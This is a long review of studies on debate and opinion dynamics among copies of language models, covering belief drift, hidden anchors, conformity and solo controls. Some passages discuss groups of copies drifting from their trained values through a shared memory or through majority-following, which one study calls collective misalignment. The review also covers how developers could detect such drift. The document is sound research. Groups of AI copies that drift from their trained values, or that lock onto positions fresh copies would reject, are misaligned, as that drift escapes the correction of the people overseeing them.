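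A group that has drifted to 40% has no tendency to return to 60%, because its expected belief in the next round is 40%. Later rounds move it less, since five new answers join a growing total. Across many such groups, the standard deviation of belief is about 0.15 after five rounds and approaches 0.17 in the long run. Each group settles at its own value, which all five copies share, so comparing the copies with each other would not reveal how far the group had drifted. With 100 copies instead of five, the long-run standard deviation is about 0.06, because more of the random draws cancel in each round.

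The theorem concerns the belief of a single agent, but a vote can be more accurate than any one voter. In this example, a vote on the copies' first answers is right 68.3% of the time. If the copies debate for one round before voting, the figure drops to 66.7%. The vote loses more accuracy in groups whose belief fell than it gains in groups whose belief rose.

### Debate against voting in experiments

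Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks: arithmetic, school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, two tests of common sense, and a test that asks which of two replies is more helpful and less harmful. The averages were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
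| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Five rounds through a central agent | 66.7% | 56.7% |

Much of Qwen's loss comes from arithmetic, where voting got 99% of questions right and five rounds of debate reduced this to 67%. Voting leads by an average of only about two points on the other six benchmarks, and debate is slightly ahead on three of them.

Earlier studies had often found that debate beat voting. Choi and colleagues suspect that software errors in reading the final answers explain some of those results. When they scored the school mathematics test with an older method, debate got 75% and voting 67%. After they told the agents to put their final answers in a fixed format, voting got 94% and debate 89%.

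To test the theorem itself, the researchers tracked the copies' average accuracy before any vote. From the first round of debate to the fifth, it stayed within about one point on four of Qwen's seven benchmarks, but it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The first exchange sometimes changed accuracy too. A single Qwen agent scored 81% on arithmetic, while the five copies averaged only 54% after one round of debate. A more direct test supported the theorem better. On formal logic, the researchers reran the next round five times from the same point, and the average result was within about two points of the previous accuracy for both models.

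These are small models released in 2024. Choi and colleagues also tested the larger Qwen2.5-32B on two benchmarks, and three copies of GPT-4 on four benchmarks. When every copy read all the others' answers, voting and debate differed by at most about 1.5 points. Debate through a central agent did much worse on school mathematics, where Qwen2.5-32B scored 11 to 14 points lower than it did with voting.

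In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) tested seven newer models, all different rather than copies of one. The models judged whether computer programs were correct, first alone and then in three rounds of debate. On the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, the panel's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in the first round and reached 99.3% by the third. The panel made 24 errors before the debate, with at least one model dissenting on 16 of them, and 22 errors afterwards, all unanimous.

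Most of this agreement did not require contact between the models. When Shu asked them to reconsider without seeing the other verdicts, unanimity rose about 80% as much as it did in the debate. The other verdicts mainly affected the direction of the changes. When Shu showed the models random verdicts, 89.5% of the changes went towards the random majority. These 291 programs were easier than the full set of 600, so the results may not hold for the most disputed cases.

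The Dirichlet model has trouble explaining near-total agreement. If copies in the model settle at 60% belief in an answer, they should keep splitting their answers about three to two. But Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that groups of seven copies on one benchmark tended to end up with either all seven right or none.

Two simple rules could produce such groups from copies that start at 60%:

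- **Each copy adopts the answer of a randomly chosen peer.** In the end, 60% of groups are unanimously right and 40% unanimously wrong. The average stays at 60%, as in the theorem, but the standard deviation between groups is 0.49 instead of 0.17.
- **Each copy adopts the majority answer.** With five copies, 68% of groups end up unanimously right, exactly as if they had voted at the start.

Under the second rule, accuracy rises on questions that most copies get right and falls on questions that most get wrong. These effects can cancel across a benchmark, so the flat averages that Choi and colleagues observed fit their theorem but do not show that belief stays neutral on each question.

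### What can make debate improve beliefs

The theorem assumes that a right answer and a wrong answer have equal influence. Choi and colleagues removed this symmetry by fixing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds of debate, Qwen's average rose from about 71% to 83%, but this method requires knowing the answers in advance. Two practical versions that used the majority answer as a guide reached 75% and 76%, slightly below the 77% from voting without debate.

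Confidence is another possible guide. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the Dirichlet model so that confident answers add more to the counts. They proved that if confident answers are more likely to be right, the expected belief in the right answer rises. If each right answer adds 1.2 to the counts of the five copies above and each wrong answer adds 0.8, their average belief in the right answer after one round is 64% instead of 60%. If the weights are swapped, it falls to 56%.

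Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report confidence more accurately and to use the confidence that other copies reported. They also started each debate with five answers, chosen from ten to differ as much as possible. With both changes, debate beat the untrained model's vote in all 16 comparisons across two models, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. Training on the tasks may explain part of this gain. A version of Qwen trained without the reward for accurate confidence, but given the diverse starting answers, still beat the vote in four of eight comparisons.

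Diversity alone changes where the debate starts but leaves the updates neutral. For Qwen, it raised the share of debates with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91%. Zhu and colleagues' proof that this helps assumes that a group with more distinct answers is at least as likely to succeed. That assumption is doubtful when most copies are already right, because picking unusual answers then adds wrong ones. In their data on ordinary debates, initial diversity correlated very weakly with the gain from debate (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

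A copy can also check the arguments it reads instead of just counting answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, added such a "private critique" to the model. Let m be the total weight of the critique and w the weight of each answer the copy reads. Under the theorem's condition,

expected new belief = p + δ / (S + m + w·n)

Here δ is the weight the critique is expected to put on the right answer, minus m·p, the weight it would put there if it repeated the copy's current belief. Suppose each of the five copies adds one vote from its own check, and the check favours the right answer 80% of the time. Then δ is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the expected belief rises from 60% to 60% + 0.2/11, or about 61.8%. As the counts grow, the same critique moves the belief less. Copies that read the same arguments also make more similar errors, so the final vote helps less. Liu and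 colleagues use these two effects to explain why debate often helps in the first rounds and then stops helping or does harm.

They also trained models to be better critics. During training, a model solved a mathematics problem several times, read two of its own solutions and answered again, earning a reward for correct answers at both stages. After ordinary training on the same problems, one round of debate among five copies of Qwen3-8B lowered the average score on four mathematics tests by 0.6 points compared with a vote. After the debate training, it raised the score by 4.9 points.

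Hu and colleagues proved a more optimistic theorem, in which debate beats an initial vote without special training. In their model, an agent's answer depends on how it interprets the task. After reading the other responses, it gives more weight to the interpretations that make those responses likely. The theorem needs several assumptions. The two most demanding are that at least one first response fits the correct interpretation better than it fits any other, and that the responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed.

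Copies of one model could easily violate the second assumption. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when agents copy each other or share strong biases. Several bad responses may also outweigh one good one. For example, suppose the good response favours the correct interpretation by 10 to 1, while each of four bad responses favours a wrong one by 2 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 16 to 10 in favour of the wrong interpretation.

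The experiments gave mixed results. Seven copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with debate than with voting on all six benchmarks, by 0.8 to 4.1 points, although most of these gains are within the margin of error. On a reasoning benchmark, debate lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B from 81.8% to 74.0% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 76.6% to 72.2%.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim et al., 2026) argues that the two theorems are compatible. Debate is neutral when the agents and their influence on each other are symmetric, and it can help when one response contains a strong signal of the truth. In the paper's system, one agent answers alone and consults others only if it is uncertain, which avoids debates that are unlikely to help.

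### Questions without a checkable answer

The proof of Choi and colleagues' theorem does not depend on which answer is right, so its two steps of arithmetic also apply to the view that an assistant should always warn users about a small risk. If fresh copies support this view 60% of the time, average support across many separate groups stays at 60%, while individual groups settle above or below it. A developer that runs thousands of unconnected groups would therefore see little change on average. But if all the copies share one memory, they may form a single group, with no others to balance its drift.

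One group could move from 60% to 75% by chance, so researchers testing for drift in values need to average over many groups to detect a systematic push. If the standard deviation between groups is 17 percentage points, they need about 46 groups to bring the standard error down to 2.5 points, which is enough to detect an average shift of five points.

The experiments described so far provide little evidence about values, because most of them need an answer key. Choi and colleagues' test of helpful and harmless replies comes closest to testing values, with human choices as the key. Qwen and Llama agreed with those choices only about half the time, as random guessing would. Their accuracy could therefore stay flat even if the copies changed many of their judgements.

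Debate did help in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), which used cultural alignment questions with labelled answers. In 19 of 21 pairings, both models did better after exchanging feedback once than they did alone. But both did better with debate than by reflecting on their own answers in only 9 of the 21, so much of the benefit may have come from answering again.

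In Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), groups of two or three recent models, some made up entirely of copies of one model, debated 50 political and social questions that had no answer key. A model's last choice matched its first 92% to 97% of the time. What the models said about each other's arguments depended much more on their instructions than their choices did. They strongly agreed with the argument they were answering in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile.

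The Dirichlet model can explain such stable choices in two ways. If every copy is almost certain of the same answer, there is hardly any disagreement to spread. If the starting counts are large, each new answer has little effect. For example, five copies that start with counts of (30, 20) have a long-run standard deviation of about 0.07 instead of 0.17.

Smaller changes could still build up without altering a model's choice. In 46 of 55 cases, Qwen3.8-27B went from completely to mostly agreeing with its own earlier position after another model pushed back. Geng and colleagues measured a large shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after debate, which suggests that values may also be less stable in other settings.

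The methods that improve debate on factual questions are hard to apply to values. Zhu and colleagues could train confidence to track the truth, and Liu and colleagues could reward good critiques, because they knew the correct answers. For a question of value, a developer could instead reward agreement with a fresh copy's answer, which would keep the group close to its trained values, including any mistaken ones.

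Without such a reward, the drift may still have a direction. If copies find arguments for caution slightly more persuasive than arguments against it, cautious answers will carry more weight in every round, as in the confidence example, where weights of 1.2 and 0.8 moved the average belief from 60% to 64% in one round. Because the copies are identical, they would probably share this tendency, and many separate groups would drift the same way.

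## Whether training pulls a group back: fitting opinion models to language models

If identical copies share a tendency to favour certain answers, it should show in how their opinions change from round to round. Pokharel and Dantu looked for such a tendency by adding one term to neighbour-averaging. In their model, copy i updates its opinion like this:

x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) − α Σ_j [x_i(k) − x_j(k)] − β_i [x_i(k) − b_i]

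The sum covers the copies that copy i reads, and α is the strength of the pull towards them. The last term pulls copy i towards a fixed position b_i, its hidden anchor, with strength β_i, regardless of its neighbours. If β_i is zero, the model reduces to DeGroot's. If the anchor is the copy's own first opinion, the model becomes a version of Friedkin and Johnsen's.

The extra term lets confidence rise above every starting value, which the classical models rule out. Suppose three copies start 60% confident in a diagnosis. They agree, so the neighbour term is zero and only the anchor moves them. With an anchor at 98% and β = 0.34, each copy closes 34% of the remaining gap to the anchor in every round. Over five rounds, its confidence rises from 60% to 73%, 81%, 87%, 91% and 93%. The anchor's position is invented, but Pokharel and Dantu saw a similar climb in a real run, in which copies of Llama-3.1-70B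 went from 60% to 93% confidence that a patient had COVID.

### Recovering the anchor

Nobody can observe the anchor, so it has to be worked out from the copies' stated opinions. Pokharel and Dantu write γ_i for the product β_i b_i, which turns the update rule into a formula for the change in each round:

Δx_i = −α Σ_j (x_i − x_j) − β_i x_i + γ_i

The unknowns α, β_i and γ_i now appear only as multipliers and constants, so ordinary least squares can find the values that minimize the sum of squared gaps between predicted and observed changes. Dividing γ_i by β_i then gives the anchor.

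When the copies agree, this amounts to drawing a straight line that relates a copy's gain to its current level. If a copy gains 12.9 points at 60% and 5.6 points at 81.5%, the line reaches zero gain at 98%. The copy may never reach that level, so the anchor is often an extrapolation. The division is also sensitive to small changes in β when the pull is weak. With γ = 0.02, a β of 0.04 puts the anchor at 50% and a β of 0.02 puts it at 100%.

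A close fit to the same data would not show that the anchor is real, because the opinion model is flexible enough to fit well even if there is no anchor. In this experiment each anchor is a list of probabilities for 42 diseases, and each copy provides only five changes per run from which to estimate it. But if the anchor comes from the language model's training, it should be in the same place when fresh copies discuss the same case again. Pokharel and Dantu therefore fitted the opinion model to two runs of a case and used it to predict the changes in a third.

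They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average change, and negative for worse predictions.

### One model with a clear anchor

The experiment used ten diagnosis cases. Three copies of a model each read a list of symptoms and named the five likeliest diseases, with probabilities. They then reconsidered their answers five times. The copies were arranged in a ring, and each saw its own previous answer and that of the copy before it. Pokharel and Dantu ran every case three times with each of three models, for a total of 90 runs.

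On the data used for fitting, the anchor model won easily, with an average R² between 0.61 and 0.86, against at most 0.37 for the classical models. On unseen runs the three language models separated:

| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Cases where the hidden anchor predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
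| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

A single COVID case with an R² of −9.43 accounts for nearly all of the anchor model's −0.94 average for gpt-oss-20b. Without that case, the anchor model averages about 0.00, still below the DeGroot model's 0.14.

The estimated strength of the pull was almost the same for all three models, between 0.34 and 0.36, but the anchors lay in different places. Llama's typical anchor was 33 percentage points outside the range of the copies' first opinions on the correct diagnosis, compared with 10 points for the other two models. Llama's confidence in the correct diagnosis also rose more than 10 points above every starting value in 77% of runs, compared with 23% for Qwen and 27% for gpt-oss. With a threshold of two points instead of 10, the figure is about 75% for all three.

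These estimates are uncertain for individual copies. The confidence interval for β included zero in 46% of cases for Llama and 87% for gpt-oss. The livelier discussions did not produce better diagnoses. Llama's groups ended on the right disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models' groups.

The Llama result suggests that a trained anchor can pull a group away from its trained values instead of holding it to them. Nobody assigned opinions to these copies, so their first answers were those of fresh copies. An anchor far from those answers pulls the group away from what a fresh copy believes, even if training put the anchor there.

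The anchor may not be a belief. Pokharel and Dantu call it the model's internal belief but acknowledge that they inferred it from the answers rather than finding it inside the model. A copy might also become more confident because it treats its neighbour's agreement as new evidence, or just because it was prompted to reconsider. Pokharel and Dantu did not run copies that reconsidered alone, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

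*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) offers a rival explanation that needs no anchor. Dhayalkar measured how eight small open models changed their confidence in 45 propositions after reading another agent's view, in 73,080 controlled exchanges. A model's new opinion often fell outside the range between its old opinion and the one it read, and some models moved away from the view they had just read. If the average exchange raised a group's mean confidence by a constant half a percentage point, the mean would climb from 20% to 100% in 160 exchanges.

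In simulations of 10,000 agents that followed the measured rules, the populations for four of the eight models ended up confident in false claims. The pattern of who read whom explained almost none of the outcome.

An anchor's pull weakens as opinions approach it and reverses if they pass it, while a constant push continues until opinions reach the end of the scale. Over five rounds, the two explanations can predict much the same opinions.

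### Groups that end near the model's own view

The copies of Llama started from their own answers. Several other experiments assigned the starting opinions, making it easier to see whether a group returns to the model's usual view.

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, told 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash to start out for, neutral or against on topics such as bitcoin and remote work, and let them exchange messages for 80 rounds. The copies usually came to agree, and DeGroot's model closely matched how quickly they did so. But it predicted their final stance correctly 32% of the time, about the same as guessing (33%). Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could still turn against it, and groups discussing veganism leaned the other way. The network affected how fast the copies agreed, but the topic had more influence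 on the stance they reached.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured how much each possible influence contributes to an agent's opinion. They simulated social networks of 30 agents posting about climate change, vaccines and gun control, using small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Their fullest opinion model makes an agent's next opinion a weighted average of its latest opinion, its neighbours' opinions, its first opinion and a position b that all agents share. A further setting, which gives like-minded neighbours more weight, made almost no difference. For each language model and topic, they fitted the weights on 24 runs and tested them on eight others.

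Adding the shared position reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. The shared position had a weight between 0.17 and 0.37. The weight on the first opinion never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompt reminded agents of their assigned stance before every post.

Under such weights, a group's starting opinion has little effect on its final one. In the fit for Llama on climate change, on a scale from −1 to 1, a group that starts unanimously at −1 would end at about 0.57, and one that starts at 1 would end at about 0.70. The fitted weights on neighbours were also close to zero for Llama's agents, between 0.004 and 0.036, so most of this movement might have happened without any contact between agents. The weights on neighbours were usually higher for Qwen's and Gemma's agents.

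Probine and colleagues warn against reading b as the model's opinion, since it may also reflect the prompts or the way they scored the posts. The scoring is a real concern because, until an agent had posted, they scored the instruction that assigned its stance, and afterwards they scored its posts. If the scoring method treats instructions and posts differently, the switch alone could look like a pull towards a shared position.

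Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*. They had two copies of one model discuss 12 statements, starting from every combination of five assigned opinions, and repeated this for six models. They also asked each model for its opinion without assigning one. Most pairs moved towards a particular position on each topic, usually within the first round or two, and that position was often close to the opinion the model gave when none was assigned. The pull towards that position explained more of the movement than any other single factor.

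However, the end point did not always reflect a view about the topic, because Llama-3.1-8B tended to agree with a statement whichever way it was worded. Its copies could therefore drift towards both "the global distribution of wealth is fair" and its negation. Detecting this requires asking the question both ways.

Brockers and colleagues also came closest to testing whether training sets the anchor. They fine-tuned (further trained) five versions of the open model Mixtral on messages about climate change from the app Telegram. Each version got 725 messages expressing one level of agreement that climate change matters, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The positions that copies moved toward in conversation shifted in the same order. Copies of the version trained on strong disagreement moved toward a position on the disagreeing side, which did not happen with any model without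 this training.

This is good evidence that training can move an anchor, although it covers one model and one topic. The prompts also assigned each version the opinion it had been trained on, and ordinary Mixtral showed a weaker shift of the same kind from the prompts alone.

### Copies that seem to hold on to their first opinion

Other researchers report that language models follow Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, which includes a pull back to the starting opinion. The closest fits are in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026), where groups of four to eight agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and one agent had instructions to defend a wrong answer. Across six models, the rule fitted the agents' opinions with an R² between 0.85 and 0.98. When the researchers fitted it to rounds 0 to 7 and predicted rounds 8 to 10, R² was between 0.77 and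 0.97.

These scores are not comparable with the 0.44 for Llama, because Abedini and colleagues predicted the level of each opinion, while Pokharel and Dantu predicted the changes. An opinion that has settled at 80% is easy to predict at 80%. When Pokharel and Dantu also ran the anchor model forward from the first answers in the Llama COVID case, it predicted levels with an R² of at least 0.98 in all three held-out runs, but its R² for the changes was 0.22, 0.18 and −0.76. Abedini and colleagues also predicted later rounds of a discussion whose beginning they had already used, not a new discussion.

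Their rule is also ambiguous about the anchor, the fixed belief that agents are pulled back toward. They describe it both as an agent's initial belief and as a prior that may come from training or from the system prompt. When agents start from their own answers, the initial belief and the prior are often nearly the same, so a good fit does not show which one agents return to.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, avoided trained views by choosing a question with no answer, "What kind of person is Noah?" Five copies with different assigned attitudes to this fictional person talked for 20 rounds. In one version, the context always included each copy's first opinion. The results were largely consistent with Friedkin and Johnsen's rule for four of the five models, all except Mistral Large, but the first opinion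 received only 2% to 18% of the weight on average. The researchers did not test the fit on new discussions. Because the copies could reread their first opinions, the result is better evidence of how they use text in their context than of any pull from training.

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) compared several rules on more recent models. Ten copies of a model received short personas, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical, and discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. After each round, each copy answered the same six survey questions, and its answers were converted into an opinion score between −1 and 1. The paper chose the best rule using a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

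Friedkin and Johnsen's rule fit best for three of the six models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. For Claude Sonnet 5, a rule that pulls opinions towards the ends of the scale fit best. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, a rule that pulls opinions towards a common point at −0.29, slightly against subsidies, fit best in four of five runs. The leading rules were tied for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The result for Claude Opus 5 is harder to interpret because its copies also converged without discussion. When they only answered the survey each round, the spread of their opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.14, about as far as it did with discussion (0.16). Friedkin and Johnsen's rule can't produce this, since an agent with no neighbours never leaves its starting opinion. Something in the language model was pulling the copies together. The starting opinions were evenly spaced around zero, so a pull towards a moderate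 view would look much like averaging. GPT-4.1's copies instead moved apart without discussion, to a spread of 0.60, and discussion brought the spread down to 0.34.

Contact did matter when the personas were strongly committed. Every copy of Claude Opus 5 stayed on its assigned side of the issue when alone, but only 60% did in discussion. All copies of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash kept their sides in both conditions.

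The best-fitting rule also changed with the setting. When the topic was a four-day working week, Friedkin and Johnsen's rule fitted Claude Sonnet 5 best, and the pull towards the ends of the scale fitted Gemini 3.7 Flash best. In a larger and longer version of the first discussion, GPT-4.1 mostly fitted a common point instead. The ranking of the models by how much disagreement remained at the end stayed fairly stable. Models from the same company could rank far apart, with GPT-4.1 near the top and GPT-5.6 Sol near the bottom, so how one model updates is a poor guide to how its successor will.

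### Copies that build on their latest opinion

In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026), Yang had groups of six copies of a model discuss in free text, then predicted each copy's new opinion from its first opinion, its latest opinion and the average of its neighbours' opinions. For Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, whose opinions moved, the first opinion had almost no influence (a weight of at most 0.08), and the latest opinion had the largest weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7 Max barely moved, so their first and latest opinions were nearly identical and Yang could not separate the effects of the two with this method.

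Yang also has a test for a pull towards the model's own view. The idea is to start many groups at different average opinions m₀ and see where they end. If p is the view the model gives when asked alone, the final average should be

m* = (1 − κ) m₀ + κ p

With κ = 0, the group keeps its starting average, so raising that average by ten points also raises the final average by ten points. With κ = 1, the group ends at p wherever it starts.

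Whether training pulled a group back depended on the topic. On four debatable topics, including remote work and nuclear power, groups of all four models tested stayed within about 1.5 points of their starting average on a 100-point scale. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude's and GPT's groups fell by 46 points on average, almost exactly the distance to the models' own view. DeepSeek's groups fell by 18 points, and Gemini's hardly fell at all.

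The opinion scale stops at zero, which might have distorted that result. Yang therefore repeated the test with factual questions whose answers lie between the ends of the scale. When asked what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, groups of Qwen, GPT and Claude ended near 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90. Groups of DeepSeek and Gemini stayed near their starting points.

The result for debatable topics is hard to reconcile with the pull that Yazici and colleagues found on bitcoin and veganism. Yang's copies stated opinions as numbers in this test, while the Gemini copies wrote arguments, which might explain the difference. A model can easily average numbers without a view of the topic, but writing an argument draws on what it has learned about the topic. The models were also different, so this explanation is only a guess.

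Measurements on pairs predicted group behaviour poorly, so a developer who wants to know how a group will drift has to test a group. When a single neighbour's number rose by 10 points, DeepSeek's opinion rose by 4.3, the most of the five models, and Claude's by 1.5, the least. But in free-text groups of six, Claude's copies converged and DeepSeek's stayed far apart.

### What each kind of tie does to drift

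The same small push has very different results under each rule. Suppose the shared notebook pushes every copy's belief that the failing payment test is harmless up by one percentage point per round. All copies start at the fresh view of 20%, and any pull closes 10% of the gap per round.

| What holds the copies | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pull to their starting opinion | 27% | 30% | 30% |
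| Only their latest opinion | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| A hidden anchor at 60% | 53% | 70% | 70% |

A pull toward the starting opinion limits the shift to ten points, while a pull toward only the latest opinion lets the pushes add up. With the hidden anchor, most of the movement doesn't come from the notebook, because the group would have gone to 60% without it.

In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), real language models pass opinions to each other in language, and every model distorts them slightly. Llama, for instance, shifts them downwards. When nothing pulled the agents back towards their starting opinions, these distortions built up in some groups until they reached a confident but wrong consensus. With such a pull, the same models stayed much closer to the correct value.

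But a pull toward the starting opinion protects trained values only if the copies start from them. A copy that reads the notebook before it forms a view may start at 80%, and the pull would then hold it near there and resist correction. A pull toward the fresh view of 20% would bring it back. So when copies share a memory, a pull toward the first opinion of the session could preserve drift from earlier sessions.

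An anchor that comes from training would also pull a group back toward any mistakes that training left in the model, as voting does. The anchor may even be a position that fresh copies do not state when first asked, as Llama's is.

### An experiment that would separate them

None of these studies can fully distinguish the three rules. When copies start from their own answers, their first opinions are almost the same as the trained view, and when they barely change their opinions, the latest ones stay close to the first. Yang's test detects a pull toward the trained view, but it can't distinguish a group that holds on to its first opinions from one that only averages its latest opinions, because both would keep their starting average.

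An experimenter could pull the three apart by changing the copies' latest opinion in the middle of a discussion. Suppose fresh copies give a claim 50% on average. The experimenter assigns a group a starting opinion of 30%, lets it talk for ten rounds, and then edits the latest answers in every context to 70%. If the anchor is at 50%, the three rules predict different outcomes:

| What holds the copies | Before the edit | After the edit |
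|---|---|---|
| A pull to their starting opinion | Stay at 30% | Return to 30% |
| Only their latest opinion | Stay at 30% | Stay at 70% |
| A hidden anchor at 50% | Move to 50% | Return to 50% |

A constant push of the kind Dhayalkar describes would show up as movement in the same direction before and after the edit, without slowing.

Half of the groups should keep their first answers in context, and the other half should have them removed. If the return to 30% disappears without those answers, the copies were rereading their first opinion, and a summary that left it out would remove the protection against drift. Other groups should start at 10% and at 90%, because a real anchor would bring them all to the same value. Making the same changes to copies that work alone would show how much of the movement depends on contact between copies. The experimenter should choose claims for which fresh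 answers fall well inside the scale, and ask about each claim and its negation to detect a habit of agreeing.

To test whether training sets the anchor, the experimenter could then fine-tune a second version of the model so that its fresh copies answer 65% instead of 50%, and give both versions' groups the same starting opinions. If the anchor is the trained view, the second version's groups should end up about 15 points higher than the first's. If both end up in the same place, something that this training did not change is attracting them.

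## What groups of copies do that the same copies alone do not

In one of the experiments above, copies of Claude Opus 5 converged over repeated surveys even without contact. Someone who watched only the groups that talked would have attributed the convergence to discussion. A solo control, in which the same copies work without contact, guards against this mistake.

*BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026), which measured how similar agents' texts become when they exchange messages, had no such control. Each agent also reread its own previous output, which might have made its answers more uniform even without the other agents. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit on the other agents' influence.

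### Twenty-five copies, together and alone

Fadel and colleagues paired every group run with a solo run. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each group run, 25 copies of one model discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or left-wing versus right-wing politics for ten rounds. Each copy had a role, such as nurse or accountant, and an assigned view on a seven-point scale from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). Twelve copies started on each side and one was neutral. From the second round on, each copy read its own last statement and those of its neighbours before writing a new one. Another model, Gemma 2 9B, then scored the stance in each statement.

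The solo run began with the same 25 opening statements, word for word, but after that each copy read only its own statements. Apart from chance, any later difference between the two runs must come from reading what the other copies wrote.

The researchers measured the variance of the stances, which is 0 when all copies hold the same stance and 1 when half are at each end of the scale. They call a fall in this variance opinion homogenisation. It averaged 0.573 in the first round. After ten rounds, the averages over 36 runs of each kind were:

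| Condition | Other copies each copy read | Variance | Average loss per run | Variance lost beyond the solo run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0.324 | 44% | – |
| Everyone reads everyone | 24 | 0.075 | 86% | 0.249 |
| Two loosely linked blocks | 6 to 7 | 0.097 | 82% | 0.227 |
| Ring with a few shortcuts | 6 | 0.165 | 70% | 0.159 |

Discussion seems to have caused only part of the loss in variance. Variance fell by 0.498 in groups where every copy read all the others, but it also fell by 0.249, exactly half as much, among copies working alone. Groups still ended less varied than their solo controls in 98 of 108 comparisons.

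The variance among solo copies fell between rounds 1 and 2, then stayed level. Only the first prompt told copies to match the strength of their wording to their assigned view, so the change of instructions may explain part of this drop. The groups had the same change of instructions, but their variance kept falling afterwards.

The shape of the network mattered less than whether copies had contact at all. Groups in which every copy read every other copy lost more variance than groups on the ring, but this difference was no longer statistically clear when the researchers used the copies' self-reported stances. Each copy in the fully connected groups also had four times as many neighbours, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the network's shape from the effect of the amount of reading.

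### Agreement at one end of the scale

The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups and fell to 0.60 in copies working alone. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every copy that still held a view ended on the same side, and in 21 of those runs, all 25 copies ended at the same extreme. Averaging all the views with equal weight, as in DeGroot's model, would also have reduced the variance, but the copies would have ended near neutral.

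*Physics of Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in more than 10,000 simulated groups that answered yes-or-no questions. Repeated interaction increased the agents' conviction, and groups that started out indifferent moved towards agreement.

Fadel and colleagues did not test what caused the one-sided endings. A tendency to follow the majority could have caused them, because any small lead would attract more followers. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues measured this tendency across nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026). They showed a copy which opinion each of the others currently supported and asked it to choose. The copies had no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompt offered no reward for agreeing.

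Let m be the lead of opinion A over opinion B, from −1 (everyone supports B) to 1 (everyone supports A). For almost all models and topics, the probability that a copy chose A followed the curve

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here β measures how strongly copies follow the majority, and h is their own leaning towards A. The group stops moving, on average, when m = tanh(β(m + h)).

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. A copy that sees an even split chooses A 60% of the time, and a group that starts evenly split ends with about 99% support for A. But if support for A starts below about 40%, it falls to less than 4% and stays there for a long time, even though every copy leans towards A. If h is 0.3 instead, a copy that sees an even split chooses A 77% of the time, and the group returns to A from any starting point. For β above 1, a group can get stuck against its own leaning only if the size of h is below

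h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

which is about 0.27 when β = 2.

Groups of Gemma 3 27B were below this limit for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, Gemini groups for 60% and ChatGPT groups for 30%. For example, Gemma groups that started evenly split between gender self-identification and classification by biological sex always moved towards self-identification. But when 90% of the copies started out favouring biological sex, almost every group stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups returned to renewables from every starting point.

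A group can therefore hold a position that its copies would reject if they started afresh. However, the copies in this experiment saw only how many others held each view. They might follow a majority less readily if they also had to weigh the majority's arguments.

Newer models may be harder to sway. The groups in Yang's experiments stayed close to their starting average on debatable topics, although those copies exchanged numbers instead of arguments.

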